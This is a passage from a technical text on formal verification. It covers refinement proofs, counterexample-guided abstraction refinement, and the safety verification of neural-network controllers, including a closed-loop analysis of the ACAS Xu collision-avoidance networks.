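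Alternating refinement rejects the earlier machine with the disconnected stop command if "stop" is a legal input in every state of the model. It also rejects a machine that receives the command and keeps working, if the model allows no further work after a stop. The engineer has to make the command an input when writing the model, because a refinement need not accept inputs that the model doesn't accept.

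Janssen, Vaandrager and Tretmans (2019), in *Relating Alternating Relations for Conformance and Refinement*, describe the refinement rule as a game. A challenger picks an output of the detailed system, and a defender must match it in the model. The challenger then picks an input that the model accepts, and the defender must match it in the detailed system. Refinement holds if the defender can always find a match. Janssen et al. find this version too strict for black-box testing of nondeterministic systems, because it separates systems that no realistic test can tell apart. They propose a weaker version.

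Under their weaker relation, a component may accept an input that the model refuses and then do anything. In one of their examples, the model may refuse a second copy of an input, while a valid refinement accepts it and can then repeat an output without limit. A guarantee proved on the model therefore applies only in environments that respect the model's input assumptions. Some frameworks avoid this by requiring every component to accept every input at all times, but Chakrabarti and colleagues object that designers must then specify responses to inputs they know will never occur.

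When components are joined, one component's assumption about its inputs can also become an assumption about the environment of the whole system. Chakrabarti and colleagues connect an adder, which must never receive the control value 0, to a counter that runs 3, 2, 1, 0 unless it is reset. The pair is usable only if the environment resets the counter in time. Their algorithm computes this new assumption by solving a game in which the environment tries to keep the adder's input legal.

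### One step in the model, two in the code

Suppose a software agent can make payments, and its user can withdraw permission at any moment. In the model, "if permission is on, pay" is a single step, so we can easily prove that no payment happens while permission is off. The code takes two steps. It first reads the permission into a local variable, ok, and then pays if ok is true. If the user withdraws permission between these steps, the code still pays, which breaks the requirement.

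In a refinement proof, reading the permission matches no model step because it changes nothing visible. The payment must match the model's payment, which can happen only while permission is on. The proof therefore needs the invariant "if the code is about to pay and ok is true, permission is on". Reading the permission establishes this invariant, but a withdrawal immediately afterwards breaks it, so the proof fails. Matching the model's payment to the earlier read doesn't help, because the money visibly moves only when the code pays.

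If nobody could withdraw permission between the two steps, the invariant would hold and the same two lines of code would refine the model. Testing the code while nobody changes the permission would never reveal the fault.

A lock closes the gap between reading the permission and paying by making any withdrawal of permission wait until the payment in progress has finished, which delays the user. Reading the permission a second time just before paying only shortens the gap. The engineer can also split the step in the model, so that the model first issues a ticket and later pays against it. The code then refines the model, but the model no longer satisfies the original requirement. It satisfies only a weaker one, that permission was on at some point after the request, which the user may not accept.

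Splitting a step is harmless when the intermediate states look the same as the state before, as with the write to the queue's free slot. The steps into those states are the stuttering steps that Lamport's clock specification had to allow. To account for stuttering, Abadi and Lamport count a set of runs as a property only if adding or removing finite repetitions of a state never takes a run out of the set.

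A requirement about the "next step" can hold in the model and fail in the code. For example, a model may answer each request in the next state, while the code takes two hidden steps to prepare the answer. The visible record changes from "request, reply" to "request, request, request, reply", so the state right after the first request does not contain a reply. The theorem by Clarke and colleagues covers next-step formulas only because it matches each detailed step with exactly one model step. Once a proof allows stuttering, which means visible states can repeat, the safe operators are "always", "eventually" and "until". A limit such as "within three steps" can fail for the same reason, because hidden steps count toward it. A deadline in milliseconds avoids the problem if both levels include a clock.

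A refinement mapping matches each implementation step to one model step or to no change, so the implementation can take more steps than the model but not fewer. Abadi and Lamport consider two clocks that display hours and minutes and keep the seconds hidden. The model advances one second per step, and the implementation advances ten. The displays behave identically, but the model needs 59 hidden steps between visible changes, and the implementation takes only five. An auxiliary variable can make up the difference by adding stuttering steps to the implementation.

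### Neural networks as controllers

Matching steps by hand is not practical for a neural network, because nobody knows what each of its thousands of weights does. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents a method called VerSAILLE, in which a person proves a general control rule safe and an automatic tool then checks that the network always follows it.

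Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, explain this kind of proof with a simple car before turning to highway driving. The car moves along a line, and its position p starts positive and must stay positive. The controller runs at least once every T seconds and chooses a velocity v, which takes effect immediately.

The control rule is a *control envelope*, which gives all the velocities the controller may choose in each state. Here it allows any v for which p + Tv > 0. *Differential dynamic logic* is a logic for programs that combine computation with continuous motion, and in it the safety claim reads

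T > 0 ∧ p > 0 → [(control; motion)*] p > 0.

The star means any number of repetitions, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run of". The proof uses p > 0 as its invariant. The velocity is constant between two decisions, so after t seconds the car is at p + tv. Since t is at most T, this position lies between p and p + Tv, which are both positive. The invariant therefore holds up to and including the next decision, and by induction for the whole trip.

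A tool called *ModelPlex* then turns the envelope into a formula about the values before and after a decision. With a plus sign marking the new values, the formula for the car is

p⁺ = p ∧ p + Tv⁺ > 0 ∧ t⁺ = 0.

The controller must leave the position unchanged, choose a permitted velocity and reset the clock that measures the interval. The formula contains no loops or differential equations, so a computer can evaluate it while the car drives and switch to a fallback controller whenever a decision violates the formula. Another approach lets a learning agent choose only among actions that satisfy it.

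VerSAILLE instead proves before deployment that the network never fails the check. In the example, the network receives p and returns v⁺, so the verifier must prove p > 0 → p + Tv⁺ > 0 for every p.

Let T be half a second. A network that computes v⁺ = −p passes, because p + Tv⁺ is then p/2. One that computes v⁺ = −p − 1 gives p/2 − 1/2, which is positive only when p is greater than 1. Under the second network, a car that starts at 100 metres and decides every half second is at 49.5 metres after one interval and about 0.58 metres after six, then crosses zero during the seventh. A simulation of the first three seconds would miss the failure, whereas the verifier finds the failing region, 0 < p ≤ 1, without simulating the trip.

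The network's behaviour at p ≤ 0 doesn't matter because the car starts inside the invariant and every permitted decision keeps it there. To connect the verifier's result to the logic, Teuber and colleagues define a "mirror" program that computes the same function as the network. They prove that if the network passes the check throughout the invariant, the mirror program refines the envelope there, so the safety claim still holds when the mirror replaces the envelope. The corresponding simulation relation matches each state in the invariant with itself.

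An envelope that permitted nothing would also satisfy the safety claim, since a claim about what holds after every possible run is trivially true when there are no runs. That does not happen in this example, because v = 0 is always available and a network always returns some output.

Realistic envelopes are more complicated. In the adaptive cruise control example of Teuber and colleagues, full braking is always allowed, while coasting and other accelerations depend on conditions that involve products of variables. Standard network verifiers handle only linear conditions, so the team added a procedure, *Mosaic*, which splits such a query into simpler ones and can list every region where the network fails. The theory covers feed-forward networks with most common activation functions, while the implementation covers networks built from ReLU units, which output max(0, x). Someone still has to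 supply the envelope and prove that it is safe, which is probably the harder part for many tasks.

The method also assumes that the equations of motion are correct. The model and the system with the network use the same equations, so the refinement proof compares the two controllers and does not test the physics. In the example, the real car must adopt the chosen velocity at once and hold it, the controller must run on time, and the network must receive the true position. The arithmetic must also be exact, because the envelope allows the car to come arbitrarily close to zero and so leaves no margin for small errors.

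Fulton and Platzer state in *Safe AI for CPS* that the guarantee for a learning agent likewise holds only while the differential equations are accurate. ModelPlex can also generate a monitor for the equations themselves, which compares the measured position and velocity with the predicted values after each decision. Fulton and Platzer's learning algorithm stops restricting the agent's actions when these values don't match, because the proof no longer shows which actions are safe.

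## Refining a model from its counterexamples

Choosing the abstract model that a simulation proof needs is hard. If the model is too coarse, it produces false alarms, as the coarser model of the file-reading program did, but if it is too detailed, it may be too large to search. *Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement* (CEGAR) starts with a coarse model and uses each false alarm to find where the model needs more detail.

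### The loop

The algorithm takes a description of the detailed system, a set of starting states and a set of bad states.

1. Divide the detailed states into groups and treat each group as one abstract state. Add a step from group A to group B whenever at least one state in A can step to a state in B.
2. Search this model for a path from a starting group to a bad one. If there is none, stop and report that the system is safe.
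3. Otherwise, replay the path on the detailed system. If a real run passes through the same groups in the same order, stop and report that run as a violation.
4. If no real run does, the path is a *spurious counterexample*. Find the group where the replay got stuck, and split it so that the states real runs can reach are separate from the states that have the step the path needs next. Rebuild the steps and return to 2.

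Step 1 always produces an over-approximation, so if the search in step 2 finds no counterexample, the detailed system is safe. If a counterexample can be replayed on the detailed system, that system is unsafe. The result is inconclusive if the counterexample is spurious or the loop runs out of time or memory.

Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000), in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, automated the whole process for finite systems. Their tool first groups states by the conditions in the program text. In one of their examples, x and y can each be 0, 1 or 2, and the program only tests whether x < y, x = y or y = 2. The pairs (0,0) and (1,1) give the same results on all three tests, so they go in the same group. The nine pairs form five groups in all.

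### A cart that jumps over a zone

Consider a cart in a 10 m corridor that ends at a wall. At each step, the cart moves 3 m towards the wall if it is more than 2 m away, and otherwise stops. Let x be its distance from the wall in metres. A negative x means a collision, but x = 0 counts as safe.

Suppose an engineer models a cart with three zones: Far (more than 2 m), Near (0 to 2 m) and Collided. A cart at 2.5 m is in Far, and its next move takes it to −0.5 m, which is in Collided. The engineer might draw only the steps that seem natural, in which the cart stays in Far for a while, enters Near and stops there. No path in this model leads to Collided, so a model checker reports that the cart is safe. The proof does not apply to the cart, because the model omits the jump from Far to Collided and is therefore not an over-approximation.

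The algorithm would include the jump because step 1 checks whether any position in Far leads to Collided, and every position between 2 and 3 m does. The table shows what happens if the cart always starts at exactly 10 m and the checker always returns a shortest path. In the table, (2,3) means the positions strictly between 2 and 3 m, and Far means what remains of the original Far zone after the splits.

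| Intervals already split off | Counterexample | Replay from 10 m |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Far, Collided | The cart moves to 7 m and has not collided |
| (2,3) | Far, (2,3), Collided | The cart moves to 7 m, outside (2,3) |
| (2,3), (5,6) | Far, (5,6), (2,3), Collided | The cart moves to 7 m, outside (5,6) |
| (2,3), (5,6), (8,9) | None | Not needed |

After the third split, no path reaches Collided. A cart could enter (8,9) only from a position between 11 and 12 m, and the corridor is 10 m long. The other positions in Far, from 3 to 5, 6 to 8 and 9 to 10 m, lead only to each other and to Near. Being in this set or in Near is therefore an invariant. It holds along the real run (10, 7, 4, 1) and also proves safety from every other starting position in the set.

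If the cart starts at 8.5 m instead, the first two counterexamples are again spurious, because the cart moves to 5.5 m. The third is real, because the cart moves from 8.5 m to 5.5 m to 2.5 m and then hits the wall. A checker that returned the longer path "Far, Far, Far, Collided" first would have found this crash without any splitting.

At 2 m per step, no position in Far leads past the wall, so the three-zone over-approximation proves safety from every starting position at the first check. The engineer's drawing is a sound model of this slower cart, but it becomes unsound if someone raises the speed to 3 m per step without changing the drawing.

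### What added detail does to a proof

Splitting the groups of an over-approximation preserves any safety proof. If the finer model has a step from group a′ to group b′, some real state in a′ can step to a state in b′. The larger groups containing a′ and b′ also contain those two states, so the coarser model already had the corresponding step. Every path in the finer model therefore corresponds to a path in the coarser one, so adding detail here is also refinement in the strict sense, and the safety proof still holds.

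An unsound model gives no such assurance. If the engineer splits the Far zone of the drawing at 3 m and works out the steps from the cart's actual rule, the step from (2,3) to Collided appears and the proof fails. The cart is no less safe than before, because the earlier proof never applied to it. When a correctly computed split removes a guarantee, the old model must have lacked a step.

The argument assumes that the finer model splits existing groups. A tool that regroups everything from scratch can produce a larger model that is still sound but allows behavior the smaller one excluded. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) notes this for neural networks simplified by merging neurons. A less simplified network may merge different neurons, so its possible outputs need not lie within those of the smaller network. They do if the larger network merges neurons only when the smaller one also merges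 them together. Without that restriction, the proof on the smaller network is still valid, but the same property may not be provable on the larger one.

An approximate model can also be made sound by allowing enough extra behavior to cover its error. In *Neural Abstractions*, Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023) train a neural network to imitate a system's equations of motion and certify a bound on its error. They then add a disturbance of up to that size to the network's predictions, which makes the model an over-approximation of the original equations.

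### When the loop ends

If the detailed system has finitely many states, the loop must end, because every split separates at least two states that used to share a group. With infinitely many states, it may run forever. Suppose the corridor has no far end and the cart still starts at 10 m. Positions between 11 and 12 m now lead into (8,9), which produces another spurious counterexample. The intervals (14,15), (17,18) and so on then produce more without end, even though the cart is safe. Splitting Far at 10 m would end the loop, since the cart never goes beyond that point, but the replay always fails at the first step and so never leads to that split.

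The choice of split also affects how large the model becomes. Clarke and colleagues prove that finding the coarsest split that removes a given counterexample is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Their tool instead uses a faster method that may split more than necessary. They applied the tool to a Fujitsu circuit design with about 500 latches (one-bit memory cells) and 10,000 lines of code, which two other versions of the model checker could not handle. The tool simplified 144 variables, needed three refinements and found a subtle error in the design.

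The refinement loop also covers some liveness properties, for which the counterexample can be an endless cycle. For example, a traffic light must always eventually return to red. If the model merges green and yellow into one state, "go", it contains a run that stays in "go" forever. The real light turns from green to yellow and then red, so this run is spurious, and separating the two colours removes it.

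Hardware verifiers still use the loop, and it can still be slow. *NeuroAbs* (2026) replaces parts of a circuit description with unknown values, and notes that a coarse abstraction can produce many counterexamples and take many rounds to repair. Its tool therefore reduces each counterexample to the inputs that cause the violation. If one of these inputs is an unknown value introduced by the abstraction, the tool restores the code that the value replaced.

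### Neural policies

The cart's rule is simple, so a tool can easily compute where each zone leads. If a neural network decides when to move, the tool must also determine which action the network picks at the positions in each zone. *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) presents a method for this called *policy predicate abstraction*. A predicate is a simple condition on the state, such as x > 2, and states that satisfy the same predicates are grouped together. The model has a step from one group to another only if the network picks an action in some state of the first group that can lead to the second.

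An automatic solver can answer each of these questions with one copy of the network. *Bounded model checking*, which looks for violations within a fixed number of steps, needs a copy for every step and quickly requires too much computation.

The 2022 version of the method required a person to supply the predicates, a drawback noted in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023). The method also requires access to the network's weights and a formal model of the task. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann's *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (2023) uses CEGAR to find the predicates automatically, which requires handling a new kind of spurious counterexample.

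Suppose a trained network moves the cart whenever x > 2.6 and stops it otherwise. A cart that starts at 8.5 m is now safe, because it stops at 2.5 m. But the zone (2,3) also contains 2.8 m, where the network moves the cart and causes a crash, so the abstract model has a step from (2,3) to Collided. The replay reaches this zone at 2.5 m, where a move would also cause a crash, so the cart's motion does not rule out the path. The path is spurious only because the network stops the cart at 2.5 m.

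Splitting the zone at 2.6 m, where the network's decision changes, would be the exact remedy, but such boundaries are hard to compute for a real network. Vinzent and colleagues use a method that takes less computation, called *witness splitting*. The solver has already found a state where the network picks the required action, here 2.8 m, and the tool adds the predicate x < 2.8 to separate that state from the replayed one. It also adds the predicate's weakest preconditions for the earlier steps, x < 5.8 and x < 8.8, so that the model preserves the distinction along the whole path. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Generalized Graph Transformation Systems (Full Version)* (2025) also uses weakest preconditions to remove spurious paths, in systems whose states are graphs.

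After this split the solver may find another witness at 2.7 m, then one at 2.65 m, and with real-valued positions this could continue forever. Vinzent and colleagues allow only bounded integer variables, so there are finitely many states and the loop ends.

Their replay first looks for a run with the right sequence of actions while ignoring the network, then checks whether the network would choose those actions along that run. If it would not, a different run with the same actions might still be a real violation, but checking all such runs would again require one copy of the network per step. This shortcut can delay the discovery of a violation but cannot hide it permanently, because every later model is still an over-approximation and so contains the violation.

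Tests of the tool covered 27 policies for stacking blocks, solving sliding-tile puzzles and driving a delivery truck across a bridge with limited capacity. Each policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. With a limit of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory per policy, the version with witness splitting proved 14 policies safe, found real violations in 6 and left 7 undecided. The quickest safety proof took 8.6 seconds and the slowest nearly the full 12 hours. The general-purpose model checker nuXmv proved none of the policies safe, but in three of the six unsafe cases it found the violation 10 to 100 times faster than the tool did.

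Later work tried to choose better predicates. *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent, Wu and colleagues, 2023) identified which variables affect the network's decision near the witness and split only on those. This sometimes helped, but no variant was clearly best. *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent and Hoffmann, 2024) extended the method to policies that choose only among the actions possible in the current state.

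The most recent version handles chance events, such as a block that sometimes falls. Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, ask whether the probability of reaching an unsafe state stays below a limit. A counterexample is now a set of paths whose probabilities add up to more than the limit, rather than a single bad path. Such a set can be spurious even if every path in it is real. For example, if the limit is 0.5 and two paths each have probability 0.3, the abstract model may add them up to 0.6 because they start in the same group of states. But if the paths require different starting states in that group, the probability from any single starting state doesn't reach 0.6.

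The tool fully analysed 16 of 32 test cases. For one policy that stacks four blocks, it showed in about two hours that the worst-case probability of an unsafe state lies between 0.17 and 0.19. For the truck, it narrowed the probability only to between 0.1 and 1. Five general probabilistic model checkers together handled one of the 32 cases. As in 2022, the networks had two hidden layers of 16 to 64 neurons.

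### Training inside the loop

If a network is verified only after training, a real counterexample means the developer has to retrain it. *Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) instead trains the network inside the refinement loop. It divides the state space into boxes, such as a range of positions combined with a range of speeds, and gives the network the boundaries of the current box instead of the exact state. The network therefore picks the same action everywhere in a box. To bound the states that can follow from a box, the tool looks up that action and applies the equations of motion, without analysing the network's weights.

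If a property fails in some boxes, the tool halves those boxes along the dimensions that appear in the property and retrains the network. It doesn't check whether the counterexample was real, because that would require tracing the box back to a particular starting state. Unnecessary splits add rounds of training, though Jin and colleagues say the finer boxes also improve the controller's performance.

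Retraining changes the system as well as the model. A cart trained this way might learn to stop in (2,3), which would remove the crash from 8.5 m. But a property proved in one round may fail in the next, because the new network can behave differently anywhere. Trainify therefore has to check every property again after each round. The counting argument for termination no longer applies, because it depends on the detailed system staying the same.

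Jin and colleagues tested Trainify on six standard control problems, including driving an underpowered car up a hill and balancing a pole on a cart. Trainify produced controllers that passed all 16 checks, each of which combined a task, a network size and a property. They checked conventionally trained controllers with another verifier, Verisig 2.0, which proved 8 of the 16 cases, could not decide 2 and did not support the other 6. Simulations found violations in 3 of the 8 unproved cases.

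Verification time in Trainify hardly depends on the network's size. When the hill-climbing network grew from 16 to 200 neurons per layer, the time to check that the car reaches the top rose from 27 to 29 seconds. Verisig 2.0 took 46 seconds for the small conventionally trained network and more than an hour for the large one. Trainify cannot verify an existing network that takes exact states as input, and it needs known equations of motion.

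### Abstracting the network itself

The methods above simplify the states that a network acts on. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) instead simplifies the network itself, merging neurons so that the smaller network's output is never below the original's. If the smaller network's output always stays under a limit, so does the original's.

For example, suppose a network takes an input x between 0 and 1 and outputs the sum of two neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(2x). Its output is 3x, which is at most 3. The tool merges the neurons by keeping the larger incoming weight, 2, and adding the outgoing weights, 1 and 1. The merged network outputs 2·ReLU(2x), or 4x, which is at least 3x and at most 4. This bound is enough to prove that the original output stays below 5, but not that it stays below 3.5, because the merged network outputs 4 at x = 1. The original network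 outputs 3 on the same input, so the counterexample is spurious and the tool splits the merged neuron back into two.

The larger weight is correct here because both neurons increase the output. For neurons that decrease it, the tool must take the smaller weight, so it first sorts neurons by their effect on the output. *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022) adds an operation that deletes neurons, and uses the counterexample to estimate which deleted neurons would recover the most accuracy if restored.

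*DeepAbstract* (2020) merges neurons that behave alike on a dataset. The merged network behaves similarly to the original on typical inputs, but agreement on a dataset does not bound the difference on other inputs. Without such a bound, the merged network has the same flaw as the hand-drawn cart model. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) uses simplified networks to produce proofs about the original, so each one must be an over-approximation.

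Many leading verifiers keep every neuron and simplify the arithmetic instead. If a ReLU neuron's input may be positive or negative, they replace its bent graph with a triangle that contains it, and allow any input-output pair in the triangle. If the proof fails, they pick a neuron and treat its positive and negative inputs as separate cases. In each case the graph is a straight line, so no triangle is needed. This procedure is called *branch and bound*, and its speed depends heavily on which neurons the verifier picks.

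Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, use the spurious counterexample to choose which neuron to split. In their example, neuron A's input ranges from −2 to 18 and neuron B's from −4 to 4. At the spurious counterexample, A's input is 8, and the top of its triangle is at 9 while the true output is 8, an error of 1. B's input is 0, and the top of its triangle is at 2 while the true output is 0, an error of 2. Splitting B therefore removes twice as much error, although a rule that picks the widest range would split A. Li and colleagues built their method into the verifier α,β-CROWN, where it reduced both the number of cases and the running time on image-recognition networks.

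Counterexamples do not always improve the choice of what to refine. In *Counter-Example Guided Abstract Refinement for Verification of Neural Networks*, Demarchi and Guidotti (2022) tried a similar idea on ACAS Xu, a set of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, and found no gain over their earlier method. They had to search for a suitable input by random sampling, and their algorithm refined the model only once. Li and colleagues calculate the input directly from bounds the verifier already has. This adds almost no computation and lets them repeat the step for every case.

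These network verifiers check one decision at a time. Such single-step tools are still the most mature for policies trained by trial and error, according to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026). Methods that follow a policy through its environment over many steps can prove more, but they scale much less well, and their over-approximations loosen as the number of steps grows.

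## From a verified network to a safe control loop

When a controller acts, it changes the input for its next decision. If a network advises an aircraft to turn, the other aircraft will be at a different relative angle a second later, and the network may then give different advice. Whether the two aircraft collide depends on the whole sequence of advice and on how the aircraft move. The controller and the physical system it steers together form a *closed loop*.

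*Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) separates two verification problems. The first is to check whether the network produces an acceptable output for every input in a given range. The second is to check whether the physical system stays safe at all times from every permitted starting state. Tools for the first problem mostly handle linear constraints, but equations of motion are usually nonlinear, so these tools cannot be applied directly to the second.

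For five years, researchers checked the networks of the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu one evaluation at a time. In 2022, a closed-loop analysis showed that the networks could steer an aircraft into a collision.

### Forty-five networks and ten properties

ACAS Xu gives turn advice to unmanned aircraft. Its designers computed the advice in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 GB. A current flight-management computer has 512 MB of memory (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*). An early prototype therefore replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together need less than 3 MB.

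The system has seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to the intruder, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Nine values of the time and five possible previous advisories give 45 combinations, each with its own network of 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. The selected network receives the other five inputs and scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

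In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested ten properties of these networks. Each property restricts the scores in one region of the input space.

| Situation | Required output | Networks | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intruder distant and much slower | "Clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | Proved for 41, undecided for 4 |
| Intruder distant and much slower | "Clear of conflict" does not get the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
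| Intruder directly ahead and approaching | A turn | 42 | Proved |
| Intruder directly ahead, moving away more slowly than the own aircraft | A turn | 42 | Proved |
| Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right | 1 | Proved |
| Intruder far away (two properties) | "Clear of conflict" | 1 each | Proved |
| Large vertical separation | No strong turn | 1 | Undecided |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | False |
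| Intruder near after "weak right" | Strong left | 1 | Proved |

The team accepted the 35 failures because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The team planned to retrain the network that failed after "weak left". The ten properties are still a standard test for verifiers, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes them as 186 problems.

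None of these properties specifies where the aircraft will be a second later. For example, one property covers an intruder approaching from directly ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, with one aircraft flying at 980 feet per second or more and the other at 960 or more. They close at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves an aircraft sideways by less than 30 feet. All 42 networks provably advise a turn in this situation, but no advice can prevent a near collision between two aircraft at the same altitude, because a near collision means a horizontal distance below 500 feet with no vertical separation.

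The 2017 team left open whether following the advice actually avoids collisions.

### Searching backward from a collision

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove that the control loop containing the network is safe. They assumed that both aircraft keep a constant speed, the intruder flies straight, the sensors are exact, and the own aircraft follows each advisory immediately and perfectly. Conditions in real flights can be worse, so a proof under these assumptions would not cover them. A failure would be more informative, because neither sensor noise nor a slow pilot could explain it.

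A run starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (about 18.5 km) apart, where the system is not yet active. Once active, the system issues an advisory every second. The own aircraft can fly at 100 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at 0 to 1,200.

Bak and Tran avoided analysing the networks' weights by using *state quantization*, which rounds the state to a grid before passing it to the network. Their first grid had steps of 500 feet for position, 100 feet per second for speed and 1.5 degrees for heading. As in Trainify, all states in a grid cell get the same advisory, so the network only has to run once per cell. The method works for a network of any size or type. It rounds only the network's input, not the simulated motion of the aircraft.

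The search goes backward from near collisions. Only relative positions and headings matter, so Bak and Tran could place the intruder at a fixed point, flying east. They then divided the possible near collisions into 1,267,200 partitions, one for each combination of 4 position squares, 11 ranges of own speed, 12 ranges of intruder speed, 240 ranges of heading, 5 previous advisories and 2 kinds of vertical motion (level flight or closing vertically). The algorithm does the following for each partition.

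1. Compute every state from which the aircraft could have reached this partition in one second while following its previous advisory. For a fixed turn rate the motion is linear and reversible, so this set is exact.
2. Run the networks on each grid cell that the set touches, trying all five advisories that could have come before. Keep the cells where the network gives the advisory assumed in step 1.
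3. If no cells remain, this partition is unreachable. If a remaining cell lies entirely beyond 60,760 feet, report a run from a valid start to a near collision. Otherwise, repeat from the states in the remaining cells.

If the search reports a run, the tool replays it on the original system from the same starting state, without rounding. If the replay produces a near collision, the failure is real. Otherwise, the tool makes the grid finer and searches again, much like the counterexample-guided loop.

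### A turn into the intruder's path

On the first, coarse grid, the search usually found a counterexample in less than a minute, and replaying it also produced a near collision in the original system. In one case, a slow aircraft turned as soon as the intruder came within range but still could not get out of the way.

Bak and Tran considered another case more worrying. The own aircraft flies at 114 feet per second, and an intruder approaches from behind at 1,100. Their headings differ by 17 degrees, and the own aircraft is already clear of the intruder's path. The listed starting state implies that the two would pass about 4,250 feet apart if neither turned. Instead, the system advises a weak right turn after seven seconds and keeps advising right turns for 54 seconds. The own aircraft turns through almost 90 degrees, back into the intruder's path, and ends up 254 feet from the intruder.

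The sequence of turns causes the harm. A weak right turn is an ordinary response to a distant aircraft, so a person writing single-step properties would have little reason to forbid it.

A third failure involves a slower intruder, at 390 feet per second. A few seconds before the near collision, the advice switches from weak left to strong right. At that moment the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft receiving the advice, and the angle giving the intruder's direction jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran suspect this jump caused the failure. An ordinary robustness check would probably miss it, because the two inputs are far apart numerically even though they describe almost the same situation.

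### What the successful proof covers

Many of the failures involved a slow own aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran next restricted the own aircraft's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. With a grid of 250 feet and 50 feet per second, they proved the quantized system safe in about 32 minutes, after checking 3.7 million cases.

The quantized system was unsafe for own speeds of 950 to 1,000 feet per second. Refining the grid eventually revealed a failure of the original system at 964.1 feet per second, with the aircraft also closing vertically. Ten of the 45 networks gave advice during this run, which ended with the aircraft 498.5 feet apart, just under the 500-foot limit.

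Bak and Tran caution that proving the quantized system safe does not prove the original safe. Quantization does not over-approximate the original system, because it allows only one advisory per grid cell, where the original network may give several. The original can therefore have runs that the quantized system lacks, in which case D ⊆ M is false.

In the earlier cart example, this can hide a crash. The network moves the cart 3 metres towards the wall whenever it is more than 2.6 metres away. With 1-metre cells, the quantized system might evaluate the network at 2.5 metres for every position between 2 and 3 metres. The cart then always stops in that cell, and the proof succeeds. Without rounding, a cart at 2.8 metres moves and hits the wall. Halving the cells would reveal the crash, but the procedure stops as soon as it proves a quantized system safe.

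One remedy is to install the rounding step in the aircraft, so that the proof applies to the system that flies. Bak and Tran think this could be attractive for certification and usually reduces performance only a little. Another is to compute every advisory that the network can give in each cell and allow all of them, which does produce an over-approximation. According to Bak and Tran, an earlier analysis of a simpler system, HorizontalCAS, used this kind of abstraction and needed 227 hours of processor time for one fixed pair of speeds. Their own method took about a minute for the same speeds and larger networks, but proved only the quantized system safe. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) also allows every advisory possible in a cell, and uses the result to bound the probability of a collision.

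The proof for fast aircraft has another gap because Bak and Tran check for near collisions only once a second. If two aircraft fly head-on, each at 1,200 feet per second, the distance between them shrinks by 2,400 feet between checks. The danger zone is only 1,000 feet across, so they could pass through it undetected, as in the airlock example. The search covers all starting positions, so it would probably catch a similar run shifted by a fraction of a second, but that isn't guaranteed. Bak and Tran say that enlarging the sets the analysis starts from could extend it to continuous time.

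### How often simulation finds these failures

The original evaluation of the system relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Bak and Tran simulated the same number from random starting states under their own idealized assumptions, and repeated this a hundred times for each kind of vertical motion.

| | Level flight | Closing vertically |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Near collisions per 1.5 million simulations | 17.07 | 0.07 |
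| Highest own speed in a simulated failure (ft/s) | 452.3 | 343.0 |
| Highest own speed in a reported failure from the backward search (ft/s) | 881.6 | 964.1 |

A batch of 1.5 million simulations would therefore usually find some failures in level flight, but most batches would find none with the aircraft closing vertically. Even 150 million simulations of each kind found no failures close to the highest speeds at which failures occur. An engineer who relied on these simulations might have concluded that the system was safe above 500 feet per second.

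Unlike the backward search, simulation can estimate how often failures happen. But the usual measure compares the number of near collisions with and without the system, so a system that prevents many collisions can score well even if it causes a few, as it does in the tail chase.

### Closed-loop verification since then

These results concern an early prototype, and the tools have improved since 2022. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which four tools tried to verify or refute 12 closed-loop systems. One of the 12 was VerticalCAS, a related system that advises pilots to climb or descend. In the test, the pilot's aircraft starts about 130 feet above the intruder and is already descending. It must stay more than 100 feet above or below the intruder for ten one-second steps.

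The pilot can respond to an advisory with up to three accelerations, and the aircraft should be safe whichever the pilot chooses. Tools that cannot analyze every choice may use a model in which the pilot always picks the middle value, or always picks the one that brings the aircraft closer together. Two tools used both models and took less than half a second per case.

| Initial descent (ft/s) | Middle acceleration | Acceleration towards the intruder |
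| --- | --- | --- |
| 19.5 | Safe | Safe |
| 22.5 | Safe | Unsafe |
| 25.5 | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 28.5 | Unsafe | Unsafe |

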